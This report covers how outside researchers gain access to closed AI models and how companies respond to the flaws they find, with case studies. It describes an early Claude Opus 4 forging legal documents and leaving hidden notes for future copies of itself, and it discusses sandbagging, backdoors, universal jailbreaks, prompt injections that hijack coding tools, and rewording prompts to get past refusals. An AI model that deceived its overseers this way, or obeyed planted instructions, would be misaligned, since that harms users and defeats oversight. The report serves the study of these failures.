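The framework covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Many businesses build their chatbots on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A bank that adopted the framework could authorise researchers to test its own chatbot, but could not promise that the company behind the model would tolerate the same prompts. Researchers would need the frontier companies to adopt the framework too.

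### A bias test and a security test

Suppose two researchers in the United States test the same chatbot without being invited. One studies bias by submitting 1,000 pairs of job applications, identical except for the applicant's name, and asking the chatbot to choose one from each pair. The chatbot sometimes refuses, so the researcher rewords the request to get past the refusal. The researcher also opens another account after reaching the message limit.

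The other researcher looks for a security hole by opening two accounts and trying to read the first one's conversations while logged in to the second, so that no real customer's data is at risk.

| Risk | Bias researcher | Security researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking charges | The 2022 policy may not apply | The 2022 policy advises against charges |
| Lawsuit under section 1201 | No exemption, but the Copyright Office thinks these methods are probably outside the law | Temporary exemption |
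| Lawsuit for hacking or breach of contract | Protected only if the company has promised not to sue over this kind of research | Several companies have made such a promise |
| Losing the account | No general protection | No general protection |

A researcher studying bias in ChatGPT might be able to rely on OpenAI's 2024 promise about academic safety research, especially if they hold a university post. The same study of a chatbot from a company that protects only security research would depend on that company choosing not to enforce its terms.

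Yet the bias study could matter to far more people than the security test. An employer using a biased chatbot could turn away qualified applicants for years without anyone noticing, whereas a company can fix a security flaw between two accounts in an afternoon.

If the chatbot's maker adopted HackerOne's framework, the company would promise not to sue the bias researcher. It might still close both accounts halfway through the 1,000 pairs, and the researcher would have to ask the same company to reopen them.

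## Access programmes for academic researchers

A researcher whose account stays open still has to pay to use the model. Many studies need thousands of answers, too many to collect by typing into a chat window. Researchers therefore write software that sends the questions through the company's API, which lets other programs use the model, and pay for every token. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give academics some free API credits. OpenAI and Anthropic also give away subscriptions.

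### What the companies offer

| Programme | Purpose | What researchers get | How the company selects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Studying the safety and social effects of AI | Up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year | Reviews proposals four times a year |
| OpenAI ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Using AI in research | ChatGPT Plus for one researcher and up to two collaborators | First come, first served among eligible researchers |
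| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Studying safety and alignment | Credits | Favours topics it considers high priority |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Using AI in research | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Scores applications, with sole discretion |
| Anthropic Claude team plan for scientists | Using AI in research | Free seats for a year, or $15 per month for heavier use | Checks that the applicant leads research at an academic or nonprofit institution |
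| Google Gemini Academic Program | Any field, including tests of AI safety | Credits and higher usage limits | Reviews applications monthly, with full discretion |

The largest offers go to scientists who use AI rather than to researchers who test it. Anthropic offers a science project up to 50 times as much as OpenAI offers a researcher who studies whether its models are safe. OpenAI also began giving scientists free subscriptions in July 2026, each worth about as much as its $200-a-month plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). A year's subscription is therefore worth about $2,400, more than twice its maximum safety grant. The November round offers the cheaper Plus plan but to many more people, and OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* sets a target of 200,000 researchers.

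The companies have commercial reasons for this preference. A scientist who gets used to ChatGPT may later pay for it, and OpenAI learns how scientists work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists in the programme. All three work for OpenAI, one as a contractor.

OpenAI also has less say over which scientists get a subscription than over which safety researchers get credits. It received more than 13,000 applications for the first subscriptions and held a lottery among the eligible ones, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says that staff judge whether a proposal for safety credits fits the company's research priorities. The programme is open to universities, other research organisations and nonprofits,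 and OpenAI particularly wants applicants with little money. But a company that chooses among proposals can turn down one that might embarrass it without the public noticing. Google can take back credits at its discretion, according to a copy of its terms published by Tech Dev Notes (2026).

None of these programmes offers the safe harbor that researchers asked for in 2024. OpenAI tells applicants that its usage policy still applies to them, so a researcher could lose an account while using credits given for safety research. Anthropic says that jailbreaking research "plays a crucial role in improving AI safety", but it doesn't exempt participants in its credit programmes either. Winners of its science credits must also take part in surveys and interviews, and let Anthropic use their names and photographs in advertising.

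A grant does not always lead to research. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compares the public terms of ten access programmes, including all of those above except Google's. Nine programmes had published eligibility rules, but six had not published how long access lasted, and seven had published nothing about whether recipients used their access or what they produced. Outsiders therefore know little about how many flaws the credits have helped to find. Lavinda, a chemist, also won a workspace with 25 seats and asked the university for permission to use it. Eighteen days later, Lavinda had received only an automated ticket. This is a single case, but it shows that a university can delay access that a company has already granted.

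### What one study costs

*Discount/waiver for Academic Research?*, a post on Google's developer forum by Marcelo Perlin, an academic in Brazil, describes a planned study to test Gemini as an investor. The study required more than 15,000 queries, and Perlin had no research budget. A reply suggested Google's free tier, which Perlin found too restrictive for the more powerful model.

Suppose a researcher sends 15,000 questions to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a price of $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output. If each question takes 1,000 tokens and each answer 2,000, including the model's reasoning, the study costs:

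- **Questions:** 15 million tokens × $10 per million = $150
- **Answers:** 30 million tokens × $50 per million = $1,500
- **Total:** $1,650.

The maximum grant would cover about 60 percent of this bill. The researcher could halve the bill to $825 by using batch mode, which CloudZero lists at half price, or cut it to $330 by testing the weaker GPT-6 Sol instead. Claude Fable 5.1 costs the same per token as GPT-6 Astra, so comparing the two would roughly double the bill. The researcher couldn't use OpenAI's credits for Claude.

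A careful researcher can therefore run a simple study on $1,000, but testing an AI agent costs far more. UK AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens in its tests on simulated computer networks. With GPT-6 Astra, that much input costs $1,000 if all of it is new to the model, or $100 if all of it is in the model's cache, a temporary store of text already processed. The whole grant would pay for one to ten attempts of that length, before counting the model's output.

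Anthropic budgets more for outsiders who work under its guidance. Its fellows spend four months on safety research with a mentor from the company and get about $15,000 a month for computing, according to the unofficial blog post *Anthropic Now Asks Some Users for a Government ID* (2026). Over four months, that is about 60 times OpenAI's maximum grant.

Academics may also wait months for credits. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants usually receive credits four to six weeks later. Someone who just missed the September review would wait until January or February. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a proposal to study its newest model can be out of date before the credits arrive.

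### What each level of access can reveal

More money lets researchers run more queries, but it doesn't give them deeper access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three broad levels. With black-box access, testers see only the model's inputs and outputs, although this can include its reasoning and versions without safeguards. Grey-box access also lets them retrain the model and gives them a limited view of its internals. White-box access gives them full access to the internals.

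By asking a chatbot ordinary questions, a researcher can learn how much it could help a member of the public make a chemical weapon. This can also expose bias, false statements and jailbreaks. But if the chatbot gets a chemistry question wrong, the researcher can't tell whether it is unable to answer correctly or is withholding the answer.

The model's written reasoning may settle this if it shows that the model worked out the right answer and then deliberately gave a wrong one. The absence of such a passage is weaker evidence, because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

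When a chatbot refuses to answer, its reasoning may not reveal how much it knows. Researchers can find out by testing a version without safeguards, and so learn how much harm a successful jailbreak could do. Switching off one safeguard at a time also shows which of them is working. For example, SecureBio found that an early GPT-6.2 Astra had almost stopped refusing certain requests. It could see this only because OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that would have blocked those requests.

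Even then, some abilities don't appear because none of the tester's prompts bring them out. Retraining the model on a few well-chosen examples may reveal them. This gives a better estimate of the worst an attacker could achieve, and is especially useful when customers can retrain the model themselves.

Charnock and colleagues put retraining at the same level as access to token probabilities, which make rare failures easier to measure. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a harmful answer begins with four particular tokens, and the model gives each a 10 percent chance once the previous ones have appeared, the model will begin its answer that way 1 time in 10,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). A tester who can see the probabilities can calculate this rate directly. Without them, estimating it might take tens of thousands of attempts.

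A model's internals can reveal a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. A tester limited to prompts would have to guess the trigger, and retraining might not expose it either. A researcher with the weights can examine the calculations behind each answer for signs of the trigger, or of deception that the written reasoning doesn't mention. Charnock and colleagues think backdoors would be very hard to find without this access, even for a tester with all the training data.

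In January 2026, researchers relying on public reports knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, though they could have missed private arrangements. They also argued that companies could already offer access to retraining and token probabilities without serious security risks.

Academics usually get less access than the professional evaluators Charnock and colleagues had in mind. Anthropic's science credits do not cover retraining, which Anthropic offers only as a preview through Amazon's cloud service. In an older version of *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*, Google invited academics to retrain Gemini and examine its token probabilities, but the June 2026 copy mentions neither. Google may still offer both, since its documentation had a page on retraining at that time.

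### Models that academics cannot study

Anthropic reserves unreleased models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", and OpenAI's credits work only with public models. An academic without a separate agreement can therefore find a model's flaws only after its release.

Access to some released models is also restricted. In August 2026, Anthropic said its Claude Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, because the answers could help people do harm. Biologists and chemists had to use its Opus models instead. Anthropic was working with the US government to give selected life scientists access to Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants. OpenAI likewise limited GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, to qualified customers, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Rosalind for Life Sciences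 Research*.

These restrictions may well prevent harm, but they also exclude critics. Anthropic says the Mythos programme is for research and development in the life sciences. A drug developer fits that description more easily than a professor who wants to publish a test of the model's safeguards.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes applying such limits generally, with narrower access to more capable and dangerous systems. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and only for approved purposes. Unless testing counted as an approved purpose, the models whose flaws could be most serious would have the fewest independent people checking them.

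Companies also withdraw old models. *AI API Pricing June 2026* (2026), an anonymous price guide, gave June 15, 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose a researcher had published a study in May finding that Opus 4 gave worse medical advice to people who wrote in poor English. A colleague who tried to repeat it in July would have had to use a newer model. If the difference had disappeared, the colleague couldn't have told whether Anthropic had fixed the problem or the original study was wrong. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to the version they tested after a company replaces it, partly so that others can repeat their tests.

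### Open-weight models as a substitute

An open-weight model avoids many of these problems. Anyone can download its weights, retrain it and examine its internals. The developer can't take back a downloaded copy, so another team can repeat the study years later. Large models need expensive hardware, but the funding doesn't have to come from an AI company. The US government's National AI Research Resource pilot, one of the programmes Lavinda compared, gives researchers computing time.

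The strongest models are closed, and a measurement from one model may not hold for another, even the same company's next model. Older and newer OpenAI models got very different results on both SecureBio's DNA-screening test and OpenAI's hardest hacking problems. A failure rate measured on an open model from a different company is probably an even poorer guide to how a closed model behaves.

Methods developed on open models carry over to closed ones better than measurements do. A researcher can develop a jailbreak on an open model and then try it on a closed one through an ordinary account. But if a method needs access to a model's internals, as some ways of detecting backdoors do, only the developer can test it on a closed model, unless the company gives outsiders deeper access.

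### Why companies restrict access

Companies have good reasons to worry about theft. Token probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design, and fuller access to its internals might let someone reconstruct part of the model. An evaluator who works for several companies could also accidentally reveal one company's methods to another.

Misuse is a separate danger. Someone with a version of a model that never refuses requests could use it to plan a cyberattack, and leaked records of successful tests would help criminals. Access to training data could also expose personal information and trade secrets.

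Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let researchers run approved analyses through an API. It can give them temporary accounts, record what they do and invite them to its offices to read the most sensitive documents. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, could let a researcher test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but these privacy tools are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use on large models.

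Most of the other measures are common in industries such as finance and medicine. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well they would protect a frontier model. Some would also suit academics badly. A contractor may accept a non-disclosure agreement, but a doctoral student who can't publish has little to show for the work. Visits to a company's offices favour researchers who live nearby or have a travel budget.

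All of these measures take staff time, which is the reason Anthropic gives academics for not offering unreleased models or exemptions from its usage policy. It says it has to keep a "free, high-volume program" sustainable. Better security wouldn't remove that obstacle, because Anthropic would still need more people to vet researchers and supervise their access, and no customer is paying for that work.

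## Six outside findings followed to their outcome

An academic with credits and a working account can find a flaw in a closed model, but only the company can fix it. The six findings below date from 2023 to 2026, and each can be followed through public records most of the way from discovery to outcome.

### ChatGPT's training data

On July 11, 2023, while working on something else, Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT reacted strangely to an odd but harmless-looking request. Almost three weeks later, Nasr's team found that long stretches of the output matched a public collection of text, because ChatGPT was repeating parts of its training data. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team's account, includes an example with a real email address and phone number.

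Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data with about $200 in queries and no special access. Both lead authors worked at Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI, and several of the others came from five universities, so Google and the universities probably paid for most of the work.

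Several other people saw the same behaviour that August but did not realise that the text was training data. Nasr's team could check because it had studied memorisation in language models for years and had built a searchable nine-terabyte collection of internet text.

The team sent OpenAI a draft on August 30, discussed the attack with the company and published on November 28, after the customary 90 days. SecurityWeek reported that the attack no longer worked, though the date of the fix is unclear.

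The fix was also narrow, because it blocked one kind of request but left the memorised text in the model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later used two new attacks to recover thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and similar products.

### An early version of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic contracted Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them, to test an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found more strategic deception in this version than in any frontier model it had studied before. In some tests, the model forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo did not think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but advised Anthropic not to use it, even inside the company.

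Anthropic published this advice in the system card for the finished model, released in May 2025. Its staff had seen much the same behaviour, and blamed it largely on the model's willingness to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model before customers use it. While investigating, they found they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. They did not think this was the sole cause, and needed several changes to the training to correct the problem.

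Anthropic also pointed out that Apollo's tests were artificial. Most included an instruction to pursue a goal "at any cost", and some used implausible names such as "SocialMedia Co." Even so, Anthropic called the increase in deception since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model. The only evidence that it had dealt with the outside warning came from similar tests of its own, which suggested that the model now behaved about as well as others on the market. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it a "strange choice" not to bring Apollo back, but thought that companies that admit no such risks behave far worse.

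Evaluators can also withhold a formal assessment. Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 but declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In July 2026, the list of assessed models in Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* included no newer Anthropic model, although Apollo had assessed four OpenAI models that year.

### The review of OpenAI's tests for gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained copies of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what an attacker could do with the model. It asked METR, SecureBio and an individual expert, Daniel Kang, to criticise the method. The reviewers received a draft paper, details of the training data and an hour to question the paper's authors. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days.

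OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. For example, it added a test based on unpublished laboratory procedures, which the model could not have memorised. It rejected three urgent recommendations:

- **Give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best.** OpenAI had partly tried this and expected little further gain.
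- **Stop using ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures, to judge whether a model is dangerous.** OpenAI agreed that the test was imperfect but thought it measured something the others missed.
- **Work out how far refusals lower the scores of closed models.** OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions it used, so the comparison would reveal little.

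METR wrote 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them, but METR (2025) counted eight. They probably differ over an urgent request for clear criteria for when a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level of danger. METR considered that request only partly met. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not reveal them. Without seeing the thresholds, an outsider can judge how well OpenAI ran the tests but not whether the results should have stopped the release.

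OpenAI concluded that even the retrained copies stayed below "High", and it released gpt-oss. It had not asked METR whether it should.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and removed one passage from its account at OpenAI's request. The passage compared the published paper with the confidential draft. METR says its conclusions did not change, but the comparison would have helped readers see what the review had altered.

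### Joint testing by US CAISI and UK AISI

US CAISI and UK AISI tested OpenAI's products in 2025 under voluntary agreements and at taxpayers' expense. CAISI focused on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and a computer for a person. CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version.

CAISI found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer an agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. It first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but after more work it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI reported the attack immediately and the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

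A tester with less time, or one hoping for a quick bounty, might have given up when the flaws seemed harmless.

UK AISI spent May to August looking for universal jailbreaks that would get biological weapons advice out of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds of testing.

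UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI repaired the product's software, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained its classifiers. By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Universal jailbreaks still existed, but finding one took sophisticated methods and set off many alarms, so OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they found one.

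Anthropic collaborated similarly with the US and UK governments. The work revealed a universal jailbreak so serious that Anthropic rebuilt its whole safeguard system instead of patching it, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*.

Most of the public detail about this work comes from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a short statement that refers readers to the companies' blog posts for details of the improvements. OpenAI does not say how many of UK AISI's reports ended in a complete fix.

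### Johann Rehberger's month of bugs

In August 2025, the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of 29 posts, most about how planted instructions could hijack AI coding tools. Rehberger used products that anyone could buy and reported the flaws privately before publishing. No vendor appears to have commissioned the work, and in one post Rehberger mentions spending $500 to test a single product, Devin.

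In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) reviewed the first 15 posts. Vendors had fixed some of the flaws, but in "an alarming number of cases" they had not fixed them within the 90 or 120 days Rehberger allowed.

Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up*, on Rehberger's own site, names 15 products but does not add up the vendors' responses. The wrap-up, Willison's review and Rehberger's post about the coding tool Cline together support this partial tally:

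| Outcome | Products |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Amp (all three flaws) |
| Entered in the public catalogue of software flaws, which often accompanies a fix but does not prove one | Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot |
| Still not fixed after more than 90 days, with no discussion of a fix | Cline |
| Outcome not given in these three posts | ChatGPT, ChatGPT Codex, Anthropic's file server, Devin, OpenHands, Google Jules, Amazon Q Developer, Windsurf, Manus, AWS Kiro |

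The Cline report was sent through the project's official page for security problems, where nobody seemed to be reading submissions. After 35 days, someone complained publicly that Cline was ignoring such reports. The complaint was closed the same day, but no discussion of the flaw followed, according to Embrace the Red's *Cline*.

Windsurf, the subject of four of the posts, also ignored the security firm HiddenLayer, which emailed it about a flaw on August 1, 2025, and wrote again two weeks later. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) records no response before the firm published on October 17.

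### GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals

SecureBio's warning about GPT-6.2 Astra led to a fix in less than three weeks. An early version of the model had almost stopped refusing to help people get past DNA order screening. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30, 2026, and OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later. By the launch on November 17, OpenAI had produced a version that refused every request in the test.

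### What seems to decide whether a fix follows

| Finding | Who paid | Access | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's training data | Probably Google and universities | Public product | OpenAI discussed the draft during the 90-day wait | Attack blocked, memorised text still in the model |
| Early Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, under contract | Early version | Before release; no dates published | Retrained, but not retested by Apollo |
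| gpt-oss tests | Donors for METR, unclear for the others | Draft paper and test data | Before release, with a limit of 14 business days for each change | 11 of 22 recommendations adopted |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | American and British taxpayers | Early product for CAISI, safeguard prototypes for UK AISI | One business day for CAISI, weekly meetings for UK AISI | CAISI's attack blocked, safeguards strengthened |
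| AI coding tools | Apparently Rehberger | Public products | From a fix to no discussion after 90 days | Mixed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unclear | Versions with fewer safeguards | Updated versions after a week | Fixed before release |

Payment to the finders doesn't explain which flaws companies fixed. OpenAI acted on reports from a competitor's employees and two governments, though it was paying none of them.

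Rehberger's series is the most useful evidence because one person reported similar flaws to many vendors at about the same time, so the finder's skill and reputation can't explain why Amp fixed its flaws and Cline did not. Having somebody at the vendor whose job is to read reports seems to matter. CAISI and UK AISI had direct contact with OpenAI's engineers, while the Cline report sat unread.

How much a fix would limit the tool also matters. Willison thought the neglected flaws were mostly ones that a vendor could not remove without making the tool much less useful. A coding assistant that could not open web pages or run commands would be safer, but few programmers would want it.

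A company may have non-technical reasons not to act on an outside finding. OpenAI could publish its danger thresholds in an afternoon, but doing so would make it harder to release a later model that exceeded them. This may be why it ran new experiments for METR but kept the thresholds private.

Companies are also more likely to act on findings made before a launch, when they are still changing the model and have a reason to finish the work. Early findings were especially important for gpt-oss, because OpenAI cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

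Government pressure can make a company more receptive. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged jailbreak that helped with hacking. Anthropic then opened a reporting programme for such jailbreaks. The programme doesn't pay, but anyone can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and participants may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic's programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks remained confidential, though these jailbreaks could be at least as dangerous.

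Six cases are too few to rank these causes. Companies also give the deepest access to testers they already intend to listen to, so access may explain less of the quick fixes than it appears to.

### Why a fix may stop at one company

Companies train their models with similar methods and overlapping data, so the same weakness often appears in several models. A patch usually applies to only one product, whether it is a filter that blocks certain requests or extra training for a single model.

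A patch may not cover every copy of the same model. After OpenAI dealt with the training data attack, a reporter tried it on the same model through Microsoft's cloud service. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reports that the model still produced random text, though the reporter could not confirm that the text was training data.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that their attack on ChatGPT didn't work on the other commercial models they tried. But older methods could extract memorised training data from every open model they examined, and OpenAI's filter could not prevent this.

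Rehberger reported that instructions invisible to human readers could influence Amp, Google Jules, Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf. Amp's fix did not protect users of the other three. Willison traces the flaw in Jules to Gemini, the model it runs on, so fixing Jules alone might leave other products built on Gemini exposed.

Someone who finds such a flaw usually has to notify each company separately, and a confidentiality agreement can make that harder. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's private bounties leave it unclear whether a researcher may tell a second company about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share such information with each other, but outsiders can't see how much they actually share.

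### The 2025 proposal for flaw reporting

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system for getting reports to everyone affected. Its 34 authors include Nicholas Carlini, who co-led the ChatGPT study, and people who work at Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and several universities.

Longpre and Appel's first proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* is a standard flaw report. The report would include the system, the time, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, the policy it violates, and labels to help the company set priorities. If the flaw is a bad answer, the report should also include its frequency. For example, engineers would find it hard to act on a report that only said a chatbot gives dangerous advice about insulin. If the report added that a named version did so in 14 of 200 conversations on a given date,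 they could try to reproduce the flaw and compare the rate after the repair.

The group also wanted companies to run disclosure programmes much broader than most bug bounties, covering safety and trustworthiness as well as security. The programmes would let researchers report anonymously and stay in touch while the company worked on the problem, and would include a legal safe harbor like the one proposed in 2024.

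Finally, a Disclosure Coordination Center would receive reports and pass them to everyone who might need to act, including developers, businesses that build on their models and government agencies. It would delay telling the public, because news of a flaw in one model can help attackers find it in another that nobody has fixed. Conventional software has had something similar since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began passing reports between researchers and vendors.

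### What has been built since

The standard report has come furthest. In July 2026, some of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, a free online tool that turns a reporter's answers into a standard report for several organisations. It has up to 30 questions, six of them required, and shows only those relevant to the flaw. Reporters can also download the report and send it themselves.

For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 questions and classified flaws in incompatible ways. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

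In the consultation, researchers wanted short forms, while companies wanted to know the exact model version, how the person had accessed it and even the country, because laws differ. FLARE-AI's optional questions are a compromise, but a company may still have to ask for missing details.

Reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations by hand can take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). The tool it describes, FLARE-AI, was released as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

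Broader disclosure programmes have made less progress. HackerOne's standard legal promise resembles the protection the group wanted, and Anthropic's new programme for hacking jailbreaks is unusually open. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, so researchers get no acknowledgement of their reports and have no room to explain their methods.

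The coordination centre does not exist yet, although FLARE-AI can prepare reports for CERT. A centre would also need companies to cooperate, and they may have a legal reason to stay silent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned that keeping a record of known risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A company that never acknowledges a report may find it easier to deny that it knew about the risk.

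### The reports that nobody hears about

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the company's model would explain how to build a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. The public learned of this ten months later because Barton-Cooper wrote an article about it. Most people whose emails go unanswered never write one. Longpre and Appel write that many researchers don't report the flaws they find at all.

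Companies choose which successes to announce, and OpenAI had good reason to publicise a fix that took one business day. Participants in private bounties often can't give their own account. Anthropic, for example, forbids participants in its biology programme to discuss even repaired flaws without its consent. Governments can also withhold findings, as NIST did with its Arlington report.

Uneven disclosure can badly distort the public record. Suppose outsiders report 100 flaws and companies fix 30. The companies announce 10 of the fixes, and researchers publish 5 of the 70 unfixed flaws. Anyone counting public cases would find 10 fixes out of 15, or 67 percent, when the true rate was 30 percent.

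All six findings in this section come from that public record, so they probably make companies look more responsive than they are. Rehberger's series may have the opposite effect, because one stated aim of Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) is to expose unresponsive vendors.

Publication can also change the outcome it records. In 2026, the security firm Mindgard published a flaw in Cursor after receiving no answer, as it recounts in Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*. Cursor then replied through the press that the report fell outside both its bounty and its definition of a security issue. It also admitted that it should have told Mindgard directly, according to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*

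Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports of jailbreaks and publish how many affect each model, how serious they are and how long each company takes to fix them. The organisation would log each report when it arrived, so the figures would include reports that companies ignored.

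## METR, an evaluator that takes no payment from AI companies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a donor-funded nonprofit that studies whether companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It produces its own findings, unlike the organisation that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, which would collect other people's findings about AI models.

Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI. TIME reports that Barnes thought a neutral organisation should develop tests of AI, and expected to push for safety more effectively from outside OpenAI. METR began as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit under its current name in December 2023.

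Much of METR's research measures what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to fully automated AI research. It also investigates incidents and reviews companies' own risk assessments. Some of its results are awkward for companies that sell AI. In one experiment, it found that experienced programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

### How METR is funded

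Most of METR's money comes from donations. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI, which British taxpayers fund. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI models.

METR's first large-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, a donor initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts its share at about $17 million, out of $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had roughly $71 million in commitments, more than four times its share of the Audacious funding.

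METR takes no money from AI companies and now also refuses donations that employees of frontier companies make or direct. In an earlier fundraising post, it was open to donations from these employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half its funding.

However, METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies for its tests, research and engineering. At OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Astra, 1,000 test runs with 100 million tokens of new input each would cost $1 million. In the fundraising post, METR named free model access as one of its conflicting incentives.

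METR provides its analysis to AI companies out of goodwill, but donors pay the staff who produce it at close to market rates. Its *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", because METR and the companies want to hire the same people.

The companies could easily afford this work. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. If that employee cost METR $500,000 a year, the three weeks cost donors about $29,000. In effect, donors are paying for METR's independence as well as the labour.

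### From GPT-4 to o3

In the first half of 2023, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release. These were among the first outside tests of their kind, and some people thought they were audits. In 2024, METR published a correction saying that it had not "audited" GPT-4 or Claude and had not provided meaningful oversight.

It gave several reasons. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its results would inform the decision to release a model. If METR had found something alarming, it could have told the company but would then have had to stay silent, whatever the company did.

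METR's access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. It could not retrain GPT-4 to bring out hidden abilities, and it did not have access to the released version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged both limits in its system card and wrote that a reliable judgement would require more experiments.

By 2024, METR appeared to have had no special access to unreleased models since those first tests. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a blog post that year from AI Lab Watch, argued against a common belief that METR's access was continuing.

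By 2025 METR was testing OpenAI's models again. When it published its results for o3 and o4-mini that April, it wrote that it had done the work "in a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch. It had also used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

METR added that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough to manage the risks. One reason is that companies use their models internally before releasing them. An agent with access to a company's code and computers could do damage while outside testers were still waiting for the launch.

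### The Frontier Risk Report

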